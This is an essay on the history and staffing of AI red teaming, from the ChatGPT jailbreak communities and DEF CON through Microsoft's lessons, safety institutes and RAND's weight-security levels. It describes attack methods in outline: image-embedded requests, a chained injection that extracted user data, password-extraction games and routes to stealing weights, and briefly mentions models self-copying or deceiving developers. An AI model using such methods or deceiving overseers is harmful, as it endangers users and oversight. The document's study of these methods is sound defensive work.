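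Testing is also difficult because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a dangerous reply 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly miss the failure, while one who tries it 50 times has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. Whether the attack "works" depends on how many attempts a real attacker would make and how much harm a single success would do.

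### Hobbyists, experts and volunteers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within hours people were posting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of the most active posters over the next two months. They approached people who were prominent in online discussions and asked each to suggest others.

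The participants held about 25 different job titles, including research scientist, software engineer, game designer, artist and stock-keeper at a cannabis farm. Only penetration tester plainly belonged to offensive security, although the researchers did not publish how many people held each job. Curiosity and fun motivated most participants, and some also wanted to make the models safer. Several borrowed ideas freely from one another and were careful to give credit.

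Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues had no agreed name for their work. Six called it prompt engineering and only four called it red teaming, while others suggested alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" because the activity was adversarial, well-meant and collaborative. One participant used the term but called the work "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming". Even so, participants most often pictured the model as a fortress, with guards to bypass and walls to get around. They may have picked up this image from security, but it is also an obvious way to describe something that keeps refusing a request.

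By then, OpenAI had been recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 for several months. The GPT-4 system card reports that more than 50 took part and names 41 of them in its acknowledgements. Their fields were fairness, alignment, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. Gillespie and colleagues describe the group as drawn primarily from trust and safety and from cybersecurity, but these are only two of the thirteen fields the card lists.

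The experts could explore problems that a crowdworker could not judge. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemical literature and suppliers, and the model found a purchasable alternative to a compound. OpenAI illustrated the method with a leukaemia drug but noted that it would also work for dangerous compounds. In cybersecurity, testers found that the model drafted deceptive emails well and could explain some software flaws, but was poor at writing exploits for them. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse more requests about making dangerous chemicals. It acknowledged that its testers mostly had ties to universities and to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they noticed.

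The next large exercise, at DEF CON in August 2023, was open to anyone who queued. More than 2,000 people tested language models from eight companies. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to choose from 21 tasks and earned points for each success, as in a capture-the-flag contest. Some tasks came from security, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Others involved getting a model to produce false political claims, discriminatory statements or bad arithmetic. The organisers wanted people with no programming knowledge to take part, and Gillespie and colleagues note that even children took part.

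Participants in the hacking contest held about 17,000 conversations, and the judges accepted roughly 15% as successful. Bad arithmetic was among the easiest failures to produce. Many of the tricks that worked were things ordinary users do, such as asking for a story or a role-play, and the organisers concluded that innocent and malicious users may be hard to tell apart. This finding weakens the assumption behind much security work that attacks look different from normal use.

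*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including those at DEF CON, OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that testers in short sessions concentrated on failures they could produce quickly, so harder problems might go untested. Handpicked experts had months and sometimes got models without safeguards, but the company decided whose expertise mattered.

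### Red teaming becomes policy

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company red-team their models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, mentioned red teaming eight times, by Feffer and colleagues' count. Its definition of the term covered the work of both security engineers and crowdworkers. It described a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and misuse.

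The duties in the order were narrower than its definition of red teaming. NIST was to write guidelines for red teaming. Companies training models with more than a set amount of computing power had to tell the Commerce Department about tests they had already run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and models copying themselves. This list omits discriminatory output, which the definition included, and reads much more like the concerns of a national security agency. The order also did not set a level of risk at which a company would have to hold a model back.

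When NIST asked for comments, even companies with their own red teams wanted a clearer definition. Feffer and colleagues took this as support for their view that the order had treated a loose collection of activities as an established procedure. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. By then companies routinely reported red teaming when they released a model, so use of the term no longer depended on the order.

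### What Microsoft's testers concluded

In the same month, Bullwinkel and colleagues published eight lessons from Microsoft's red teaming operations, several of which would have been familiar to a penetration tester. Academic researchers had developed attacks that use a model's internal workings to compute a string of characters that defeats its safeguards. Microsoft's team found that simpler methods often worked as well or better. One image-reading model usually refused typed harmful requests but often complied when the testers wrote the same requests on a picture.

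The most effective operations combined several weaknesses. In one case, the testers used prompts in a less common language to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that got the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The building society's testers had worked the same way. A test of the model alone would have missed most of this.

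"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" argues that AI is unlikely to ever be completely secure. It recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, with the goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. It cites theoretical work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some prompt will elicit it. The security trade had reached a similar position after the verified kernel failed to reach most customers.

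The team had moved away from its origins in other respects. Its standard form for describing an operation includes an "actor", who can be an ordinary user as well as a scammer. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it, and they criticise AI safety research for concentrating on deliberate attacks. They also think harmful content is harder to assess than a conventional security flaw, because testers often cannot tell how likely it is to recur, why it happened or whether everyone would consider it harmful.

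Security categories did not always fit AI testing. To test how a chatbot responded to distressed users, the testers in one operation held long conversations with it while pretending to be grieving, depressed or thinking of harming themselves. Their form required them to describe this as an attack, using tactics from the security catalogue. The entry for the distressed user therefore lists "Defense Evasion", although a person asking for help isn't evading anything.

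### Security theatre

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the phrase "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them. Feffer and colleagues applied it to the use of red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. They still saw some value in the work, because in all six exercises they examined, red teams found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed. But they objected that an outsider who heard that a company had red-teamed a model learned very little about what anyone had tested or repaired.

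Much of this was due to missing threat models. A threat model specifies which harm the testers are looking for and, if there is an attacker, what that attacker can do. Most of the six exercises had broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour. In some of the research papers the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data. Without a threat model, nobody can tell whether a test was thorough or resembled a real danger. The Bank of England's scheme avoids this problem by naming the attacker.

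None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model, but this is limited evidence because the sample came from public reports, which would probably omit a model that a company had quietly abandoned. A stronger reason for concern is that, as Feffer and colleagues point out, a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to make it happen. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the testers' findings. To make reports more useful, the paper offers a list of questions for every red team, covering the model version, the threat, the testers' resources and who must fix what they find.

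The paper also divides risks into "dissentive" ones, whose definition or seriousness people dispute, and "consentive" ones, which everybody agrees are unacceptable. Of 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks such as hate speech, and 19 only with agreed ones such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues thought this balance was wrong, partly because training models to avoid disputed content had made some refuse harmless requests. But the two categories are hard to separate. The paper counts writing phishing emails as unacceptable in any situation, yet penetration testers write them for clients who want to know whether their staff will be fooled.

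Gillespie and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the same disagreement. They think disputed harms need more attention, from more people, because somebody in the company is already deciding what counts as harmful. They recall that social media companies first relied on employees' instincts about which posts to remove, and that those employees tended to underestimate the abuse women and minorities faced. An AI company that relies on its engineers' intuitions could repeat the mistake, and outsiders would struggle to notice because contracts often forbid testers to talk.

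For red teaming, companies use salaried staff, invited experts, volunteers and outsourced workers, whose pay and protection vary widely. Some spend their days imagining what an abuser or a terrorist would ask for, then reading the answers. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that this work can cause trauma like that recorded among content moderators, and guilt from repeatedly acting against one's own values. They doubt a claim that the DEF CON event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may avoid help they need.

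Direct evidence about red teamers was scarce. Ganguli and colleagues found that their workers generally enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. But these workers chose their own topics and could stop whenever they liked, so the finding is weak evidence of how testing for child abuse material full time affects someone. The comparison with moderators is plausible, but Gillespie and colleagues had not measured the harm and present their essay as a call for research.

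Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI companies adopted the term "red teaming" from security without most of the practice. In their view, testers concentrate on getting bad replies from a finished model and neglect the data, software, staff and customers around it. They would have teams start before development begins, by asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do, and continue reviewing the system at each stage until its owner retires it. Lawyers and managers would take part, and the aim would be to find bad assumptions rather than to collect clever failures.

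Anderson's panel had made a similar argument against relying on tiger teams. Microsoft's operations answer part of this objection because they covered whole products. But a red team that receives a product shortly before launch is poorly placed to question whether the company should have built it. Majumdar and colleagues report no test of their own scheme, and they concede that security methods may not transfer well to systems that behave unpredictably.

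### Harm without an attacker

The most serious criticism of the security tradition is that people who look for attackers will miss harm that happens without one. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that AI red teaming inherited a view of danger as a hostile person trying to break the system. That view leaves out stereotypes, poor handling of dialects and everyday mistakes.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about fares to a customer who hadn't tried to trick it. A red team testing whether the chatbot would insult people or reveal its instructions could easily have missed the error. An hour of checking its answers against the airline's own rules might have caught it.

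Security's standard of proof is also badly suited to bias. A single working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but one picture of a male boss doesn't show that an image generator is biased. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for gender bias, they wrote prompts that didn't state anyone's sex, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The evidence comes from the proportions across those images, so a tester who stopped at the first striking result, as a penetration tester reasonably might, would have none. Making attacks harder doesn't help either, because this kind of bias appears without an attacker.

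This operation is also the best evidence against the strong form of the charge, since a team with roots in security ran it. People without security training had the blind spot too. Anthropic's crowdworkers often tried to elicit discrimination and hate speech, which were among the most common topics in the sample that reviewers labelled. But their instructions were to provoke the model, so they learned what it would say under pressure and much less about how it treated people who asked it ordinary questions. The instruction to attack seems to matter more than the tester's background.

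Bing Chat showed how unclear the boundary can be. In the days after its release, it became hostile in long conversations and told one journalist that it loved him. Some of these users were testing its limits, but others were just curious. Microsoft explained that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five exchanges. The company had not fully expected people to use a search tool for company or entertainment, a mistake that more skill at breaking into systems would not have prevented.

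Defenders of red teaming could reply that the teams had noticed the problem and recruited people from other disciplines. OpenAI's testers for GPT-4 included specialists in fairness, education and healthcare. Microsoft's team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's work with outside red teamers, had studied how social media affects elections when she was at Facebook. In 2024 she and Siva Kumar organised a workshop on the people who do red teaming, together with sociologists, an anthropologist and computer scientists. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes the workshop.

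The plan for that workshop shows how far the two traditions had mixed. Participants would divide into groups by expertise, such as fairness or mental health, and each group would try to produce harmful behaviour in a popular chatbot and write a one-page report. To prepare, the social scientists would practise on Gandalf, an online capture-the-flag game in which the player has to trick a language model into revealing a secret password.

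Recruiting experts helps a team recognise more kinds of problems, but it doesn't settle who decides what to test or whether to act on the results. Microsoft's red team was responsible for identifying risks, and its product teams for fixing them. The company's guidelines on distressed users were still unfinished in January 2025, almost two years after Bing Chat appeared.

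## Who was hired, and from where, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the British government had just created a taskforce to test the most advanced AI models. The department responsible for AI policy employed only one researcher with experience of such models, who had paused a PhD to take the job. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, therefore had to build a research team almost from scratch. He recruited mainly from universities and AI laboratories, although the taskforce's advisers included the head of an intelligence agency.

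When the Frontier AI Taskforce published its first progress report in September 2023, three of the seven people on its advisory board held national security posts. One was Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, which both hacks foreign computers and defends British ones. The other four members were a family doctor, a technology investor, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

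The taskforce mostly hired AI researchers to run its tests. They had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several groups that study AI safety. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. The taskforce measured its growth in years of experience in frontier AI research, which suggests the government thought it lacked that expertise. The total was more than 50 years in September, and Hogarth (2023) reported 150 by the end of October.

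Some security expertise came from outside. Trail of Bits, a US consultancy that looks for flaws in its clients' software, agreed to study the risks where cybersecurity and advanced AI overlap. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work, specialised in verifying software for safety-critical systems and had earlier led a safety evaluation at OpenAI. Her specialty was closer to the design verification that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972 than to the work of the tiger teams.

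The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, resistance to jailbreaks, and acting autonomously, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By then it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its research leaders were Gal, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. The director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked on Brexit and COVID strategy before running the prime minister's domestic private office.

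### A director from GCHQ

In August 2025 the government promoted Ilott, and that autumn Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director. The institute confirmed the appointment after the newsletter Transformer asked about it. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted closer ties with British intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a further step away from safety and towards security and defence.

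Both articles drew their conclusions largely from Beaumont's previous employer. His own statement to Transformer was about gathering evidence for government under uncertainty, and could have come from a director of almost any background. The UK government's biography, *Adam Beaumont*, mentions that he ran an AI research laboratory, led during major terrorist incidents and advised on defence policy in London and Washington. Neither this experience nor his senior post at an intelligence agency shows whether he ever worked as a hacker.

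The institute's researchers were already testing models for hacking ability about a year and a half before he arrived, so he didn't start those tests, though he could have given them more money or attention.

Beaumont stayed for less than a year. In August 2026 he returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had spent a decade in government departments. De Zoete had been the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and had led the setting up of the institute (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). Before advising the prime minister, he founded a technology company and worked in politics, including as digital director of the campaign for Britain to leave the EU (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). His appointment is some evidence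 against a lasting turn towards the intelligence agencies, which Beaumont's might have suggested.

### From "safety" to "security"

The AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute well before Beaumont came. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

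Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth maintained that it had focused on security from the start. The April 2024 tests largely support their claims, since all four areas tested fit the new name. But in 2023 the taskforce had also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works to direct technology towards the public good, to help develop "social evaluations" of AI models. The new remit left less room for such work.

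The AI Security Institute's remit included risks that did not involve a human attacker. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). In 2026 the institute still listed alignment among its research areas, along with how AI might influence people's views. The government defined the remit mainly by type and severity of harm, so a model that deceived its developer could be a security problem, while one that judged speakers of a dialect more harshly would probably fall outside the remit.

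Critics were more concerned about the defence partnership. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted it as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where the models' weaknesses could create new dangers. Khlaaf, who had worked at a security company, was by then AI Now's chief AI scientist.

Beaumont became director more than half a year after the renaming, so he can't have caused it. Keast-Butler had joined the advisory board 17 months before the renaming and might have encouraged it, along with the other national security advisers. However, the public statements credit ministers with the decision and don't describe the board's advice. It seems more likely that the renaming made an intelligence official a natural choice for director.

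The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Yet the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI tasks that were largely about national security. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems. It would develop its methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others.

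Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the renaming put innovation, speed and global competition ahead of long-term risk and public accountability. The timing fits a political explanation, since President Trump had taken office in January. The old institute's best-known researcher was Christiano, an alignment specialist who became its head of AI safety in 2024, and the American renaming did not follow a prominent hire from offensive security.

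In June 2026, a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have adopted the British word "security" by establishing a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". CAISI instead became CAISSI that year, and its careers page now uses "SI", for superintelligence, throughout.

### Intelligence veterans at the American laboratories

The clearest recruit from state hacking was Rob Joyce, whom OpenAI named as a security adviser when it formed a safety and security committee in May 2024. Joyce had recently retired from the NSA, where he had run Tailored Access Operations, the unit that broke into foreign networks, and later led the agency's defensive work.

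The next month OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board and to the same committee. From 2018 until that February he had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations. OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). The committee replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit.

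Nakasone's stated job was to help protect OpenAI, not to test its models. But in September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee he sat on authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns, so he shared the power to act on test results. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. An adviser or board member can affect what a company does about a dangerous result without affecting how its staff write the tests.

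Anthropic's Frontier Red Team writes tests. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the team had about 15 researchers in September 2025. One was Keane Lucas, a former Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, who had just spoken at DEF CON about entering Anthropic's model Claude in hacking contests. His colleagues included three physicists and a bioengineering expert. Lucas's later work clearly involved hacking, but his rank alone is no evidence of a hacking career, since some Air Force captains fly aircraft or manage budgets.

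The team's leader, Logan Graham, had no such career. The CV that Graham (2025) submitted to a congressional committee lists an economics degree, a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, and short research jobs at Google's X laboratory and a health company. He then advised the British prime minister for two years, overseeing strategies for defence AI and biosecurity and regularly briefing generals. He joined Anthropic in November 2022 and built what he describes as the first system for testing whether the most advanced models might pose national security risks.

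Graham's career suggests that a national security outlook did not enter AI evaluation only through former hackers. Anthropic says the team's blog is about what advanced models "mean for national security". Graham could have acquired that interest in government, or Anthropic could have wanted it for its own reasons. The team is part of the policy division, under Jack Clark, and is required to publicise its findings. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that this position probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and that talk of safety and security "doubles as strategy".

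Graham told Goldman that, unlike a conventional red team, his was supposed to protect society from the company's own products. He wanted "craftiness" most, more than expertise in a particular field. Penetration testers would recognise that quality, but so would people who try to make exams hard to cheat on.

### Irregular and the Israeli units

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo moved more directly from military intelligence to AI testing. In 2023 they founded Irregular, an Israeli company first called Pattern Labs, which tests what AI models can do in realistic attacks. Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models* traces their backgrounds to Israel's elite technology units, including Unit 81, which builds secret technology for the intelligence services, and Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence much as the NSA does.

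The Israeli army selects promising teenagers for compulsory service in these units, trains them intensively and releases them in their twenties, when many start companies. Gil Shwed, a founder of the firewall company Check Point, served in Unit 8200. Assaf Rappaport, an investor in Irregular, also served in military intelligence before he helped found the security company Wiz. Lahav and Nevo therefore had a network of experienced founders and investors who understood their training.

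Technology units also need engineers and analysts, so serving in one doesn't prove that either founder attacked foreign networks. Their backgrounds were otherwise unusual for the security industry. Lahav has a master's degree in bioinformatics, and Nevo had already sold a start-up. Both had been world champions in university debating, which Calcalist links to their habit of challenging assumptions.

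Irregular approached senior people at the AI companies in 2023 and offered to help with security problems before charging for it. The offer led to an agreement with Anthropic, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally signed. Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and built testing infrastructure for the British government. In September 2025 the company announced about $80 million in funding, and it became profitable that year.

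Irregular's founders wouldn't appear in a count of former intelligence staff inside the laboratories, even though their company ran tests for several competing developers. When developers share a tester, both good methods and mistakes can spread quickly. In 2026, configuration errors in testing environments linked to Irregular affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But even Lahav described the ideal evaluator as a scientist rather than a hacker, telling Goldman that members of a team like Anthropic's had to be "hardcore AI scientists" who could also explain their results clearly.

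### What the adverts asked for

Job adverts are a better guide to the people who design individual tests than senior appointments, which show little about them. The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Cybersecurity Engineer*, starting in the second quarter of 2026, is a useful example.

The institute's advert lists a penetration tester with at least a year's experience as an example of a suitable background. Applicants need strong Python skills and experience in at least one area of security red-teaming, such as penetration testing, designing cyber ranges, capture-the-flag competitions or finding software flaws. They do not need a degree in machine learning or British citizenship. They must pass basic vetting, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check.

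The security professional hired for this job would spend about 60% of their time designing cyber ranges and CTF-style tasks, 30% on the infrastructure that runs them, and 10% on research and writing, including papers and blog posts. They would therefore help decide which tasks represent hacking skill and how to score a model that completes only part of a task. A similar advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, also lists advising the institute's machine learning scientists on how to interpret the results among the duties.

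Other employers wanted a different mix of skills. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* tests hacking ability and safeguards. The AI Security Institute is recruiting people to attack safeguards through *Misuse Red Team*, a posting open until the end of September 2026. The American equivalent is NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a general page describing teams that were not hiring when NIST updated it that month. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, advertised two related security posts.

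| Employer and post | Offensive experience | Clearance or citizenship | Machine learning, statistics or social science | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber red team specialist | One of two ways to qualify | No mention | Experience of evaluating AI models is the other way to qualify; duties include statistical analysis | No mention |
| AI Security Institute, cybersecurity engineer | Essential | Basic vetting; counter-terrorist check preferred; foreign applicants welcome | Duties include designing metrics and interpreting results | Papers and blog posts |
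| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | A plus | Same as above | Research on language models | Peer-reviewed record wanted |
| NIST, CAISSI teams | Security experts among the staff | US citizenship essential | AI researchers and measurement scientists; field studies of users | Peer-reviewed papers |
| METR, cyberforensics | Incident investigation essential; exploit analysis a plus | No citizenship rule; visa sponsorship likely | Knowledge of how developers train and deploy language models | Findings for governments and the public |
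| Alan Turing Institute, two security posts | Working understanding, in one advert | Eligibility for the highest level of vetting, in the other | Familiarity with language models, in one advert | Publications count, as does a CTF record |

This is a small, hand-picked sample from five employers, but it shows that "red team" in a job title doesn't mean the employer wants a hacker. The institute's misuse red team asks for publications at leading machine learning conferences, and lists experience of red teaming "any kind of system" only as something strong candidates may also have. Its cybersecurity engineers, whose work also involves attacks or simulated attacks, need a security background instead.

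OpenAI tried to combine the two backgrounds by accepting applicants with depth in either security or model evaluation who knew enough about the other. The person hired would have to distinguish a model that merely fails a benchmark from one that gives real attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Penetration testing is useful experience for making that judgment, while an evaluation specialist is more likely to know whether the difference between two models is due to chance.

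None of the adverts is specifically for a trained social scientist. CAISSI comes closest, with field tests of user preferences and studies of how much AI improves people's work. Adverts for security posts are unlikely to mention social scientists, so this doesn't show that these employers never hire them.

Vetting affects who can apply. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. A counter-terrorist check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the level in the Turing advert, usually requires ten. A ten-year rule would exclude many foreign machine learning researchers, but not someone who had spent a career at GCHQ. An employer that needs this clearance will probably hire more intelligence staff, even if it has no preference for them.

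The government adverts mention publishing more often than OpenAI's does, which suggests that public bodies with security links aren't always the more secretive employers. The Turing Institute accepted the security trade's own proof of skill, a record of CTFs or reported software flaws, in place of academic papers.

### Evaluators with few security recruits

METR, then called ARC Evals, was one of the British taskforce's first partners in 2023. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources. A 2024 METR job advert listed cybersecurity only as a bonus skill. In March 2026, METR combined its research vacancies into one, *Member of Technical Staff*, for work such as measuring model performance on threatening tasks. The job site Hirebase summarised the requirements as two to ten years of research experience, and software and management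 skills.

METR had studied dangerous capabilities for years, but a security career was not the usual route to a job there. In the summer of 2026, AI agents were involved in attacks on laboratories' systems and on outside organisations. That August, METR advertised for people who had investigated serious security incidents from beginning to end. They would work inside AI companies for up to several weeks at a time, reconstructing what an agent had done from logs that might contain tens of thousands of actions. Experience in intelligence forensics or in official investigations of transport or chemical accidents was a plus. The job paid $402,048 to $578,583 a year, while most of the AI Security Institute's offers were between £65,000 and £145,000.

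Forensics is mainly a defensive skill, although these recruits would also attack monitoring systems. The order of events supports the view that the task created the need for security skills. METR started looking for security specialists because its work had come to include security incidents, and there is no sign that former hackers on its staff had pushed for the change.

flyingpenguin's security blog post *METR DFIR Role* argues that METR advertised the job too late, in the same week it disclosed the theft of a digital key to its AI account. The thief had used about $600,000 of credit over three weeks before anyone noticed. A stranger also had to tell METR about a database flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data. The post is hostile and also questions METR's independence from OpenAI. But a competent penetration tester might well have found these mistakes, which is a good reason for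 any evaluator that handles sensitive material to hire some security staff.

### From the laboratories to the agencies

People also moved towards government. Leung became the British prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while keeping her post at the institute. The next month Britain and the United States agreed to exchange staff between their testing bodies, according to Transformer. The most contentious case involved Anthropic and the NSA.

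Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and tried to exclude it from defence contracts. Anthropic had wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's decision in court. Yet by April the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's strong hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release.

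In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six "forward-deployed" engineers, who work at a customer's site to adapt a product to its needs, inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (summarised in Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customised the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the justification was that America's adversaries would use AI in the same way.

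The report relied on anonymous sources, and the published summaries don't connect the six engineers with the Frontier Red Team. If the account is right, Anthropic was assessing how dangerous its model's hacking skills were while helping a customer make full use of them. The two jobs overlap because both involve drawing out a model's full ability. The engineers could also learn which abilities professional attackers value, something evaluators otherwise have to estimate from contests and simulations. Secrecy rules might prevent them from telling their colleagues.

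The arrangement was fragile. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some parts of the agency could no longer use the newer version of the model.

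## How laboratories came to guard their models, 2023 to 2026

A developer can refuse a request, ban a user or cut off a customer only while it controls the model's weights. In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, argued in an online essay that protecting AI systems from theft would matter for humanity's long-term future.

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. That July, the companies that promised the White House they would red-team their models also promised to protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff.

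None of this showed how much protection a laboratory needed. RAND tried to answer that question in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth was Dan Lahav of Irregular. The lead author, Sella Nevo, had run Google's flood-forecasting project. Another author, Jeff Alstott, had managed research programmes at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

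The people they interviewed had more security experience than a reader would expect from the authors' careers. Of the 32 experts, 22 specialised in security, including six who worked on national security for governments. Those who agreed to be thanked by name included Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who came from AI research and governance. By 2024, people in both security and AI therefore supported the idea that model theft is a safety problem.

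RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of building a model. It cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because the weights fill terabytes and most staff can work without copying them, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design and take it to a new job.

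### Five kinds of attacker

RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. Some would have been familiar to the building society's testers, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Others are espionage methods, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or tampering with equipment before the company buys it. The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover. One group is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

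RAND included an attack route in its list if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented expected the route to emerge, or if several experts testified to attacks for which no public evidence existed. The last rule brought knowledge from secret work into a public document, but readers have to trust the experts' testimony, whereas a penetration tester would expect a working exploit. The experts agreed fairly well about what ordinary criminals could do and much less about the strongest states.

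RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled access to weights, an insider-threat programme, an elite outside red team |
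| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on data output built into hardware, integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some experts believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

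The scale measures a defence by the adversary it can stop, a habit of offensive security that the Bank of England's scheme also follows. At SL4, the laboratory must also keep trying to steal its own weights. But the levels are expert estimates, and RAND described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They also cover only theft, so a laboratory could reach SL5 and still release a model that harms its users.

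### What the developers promise

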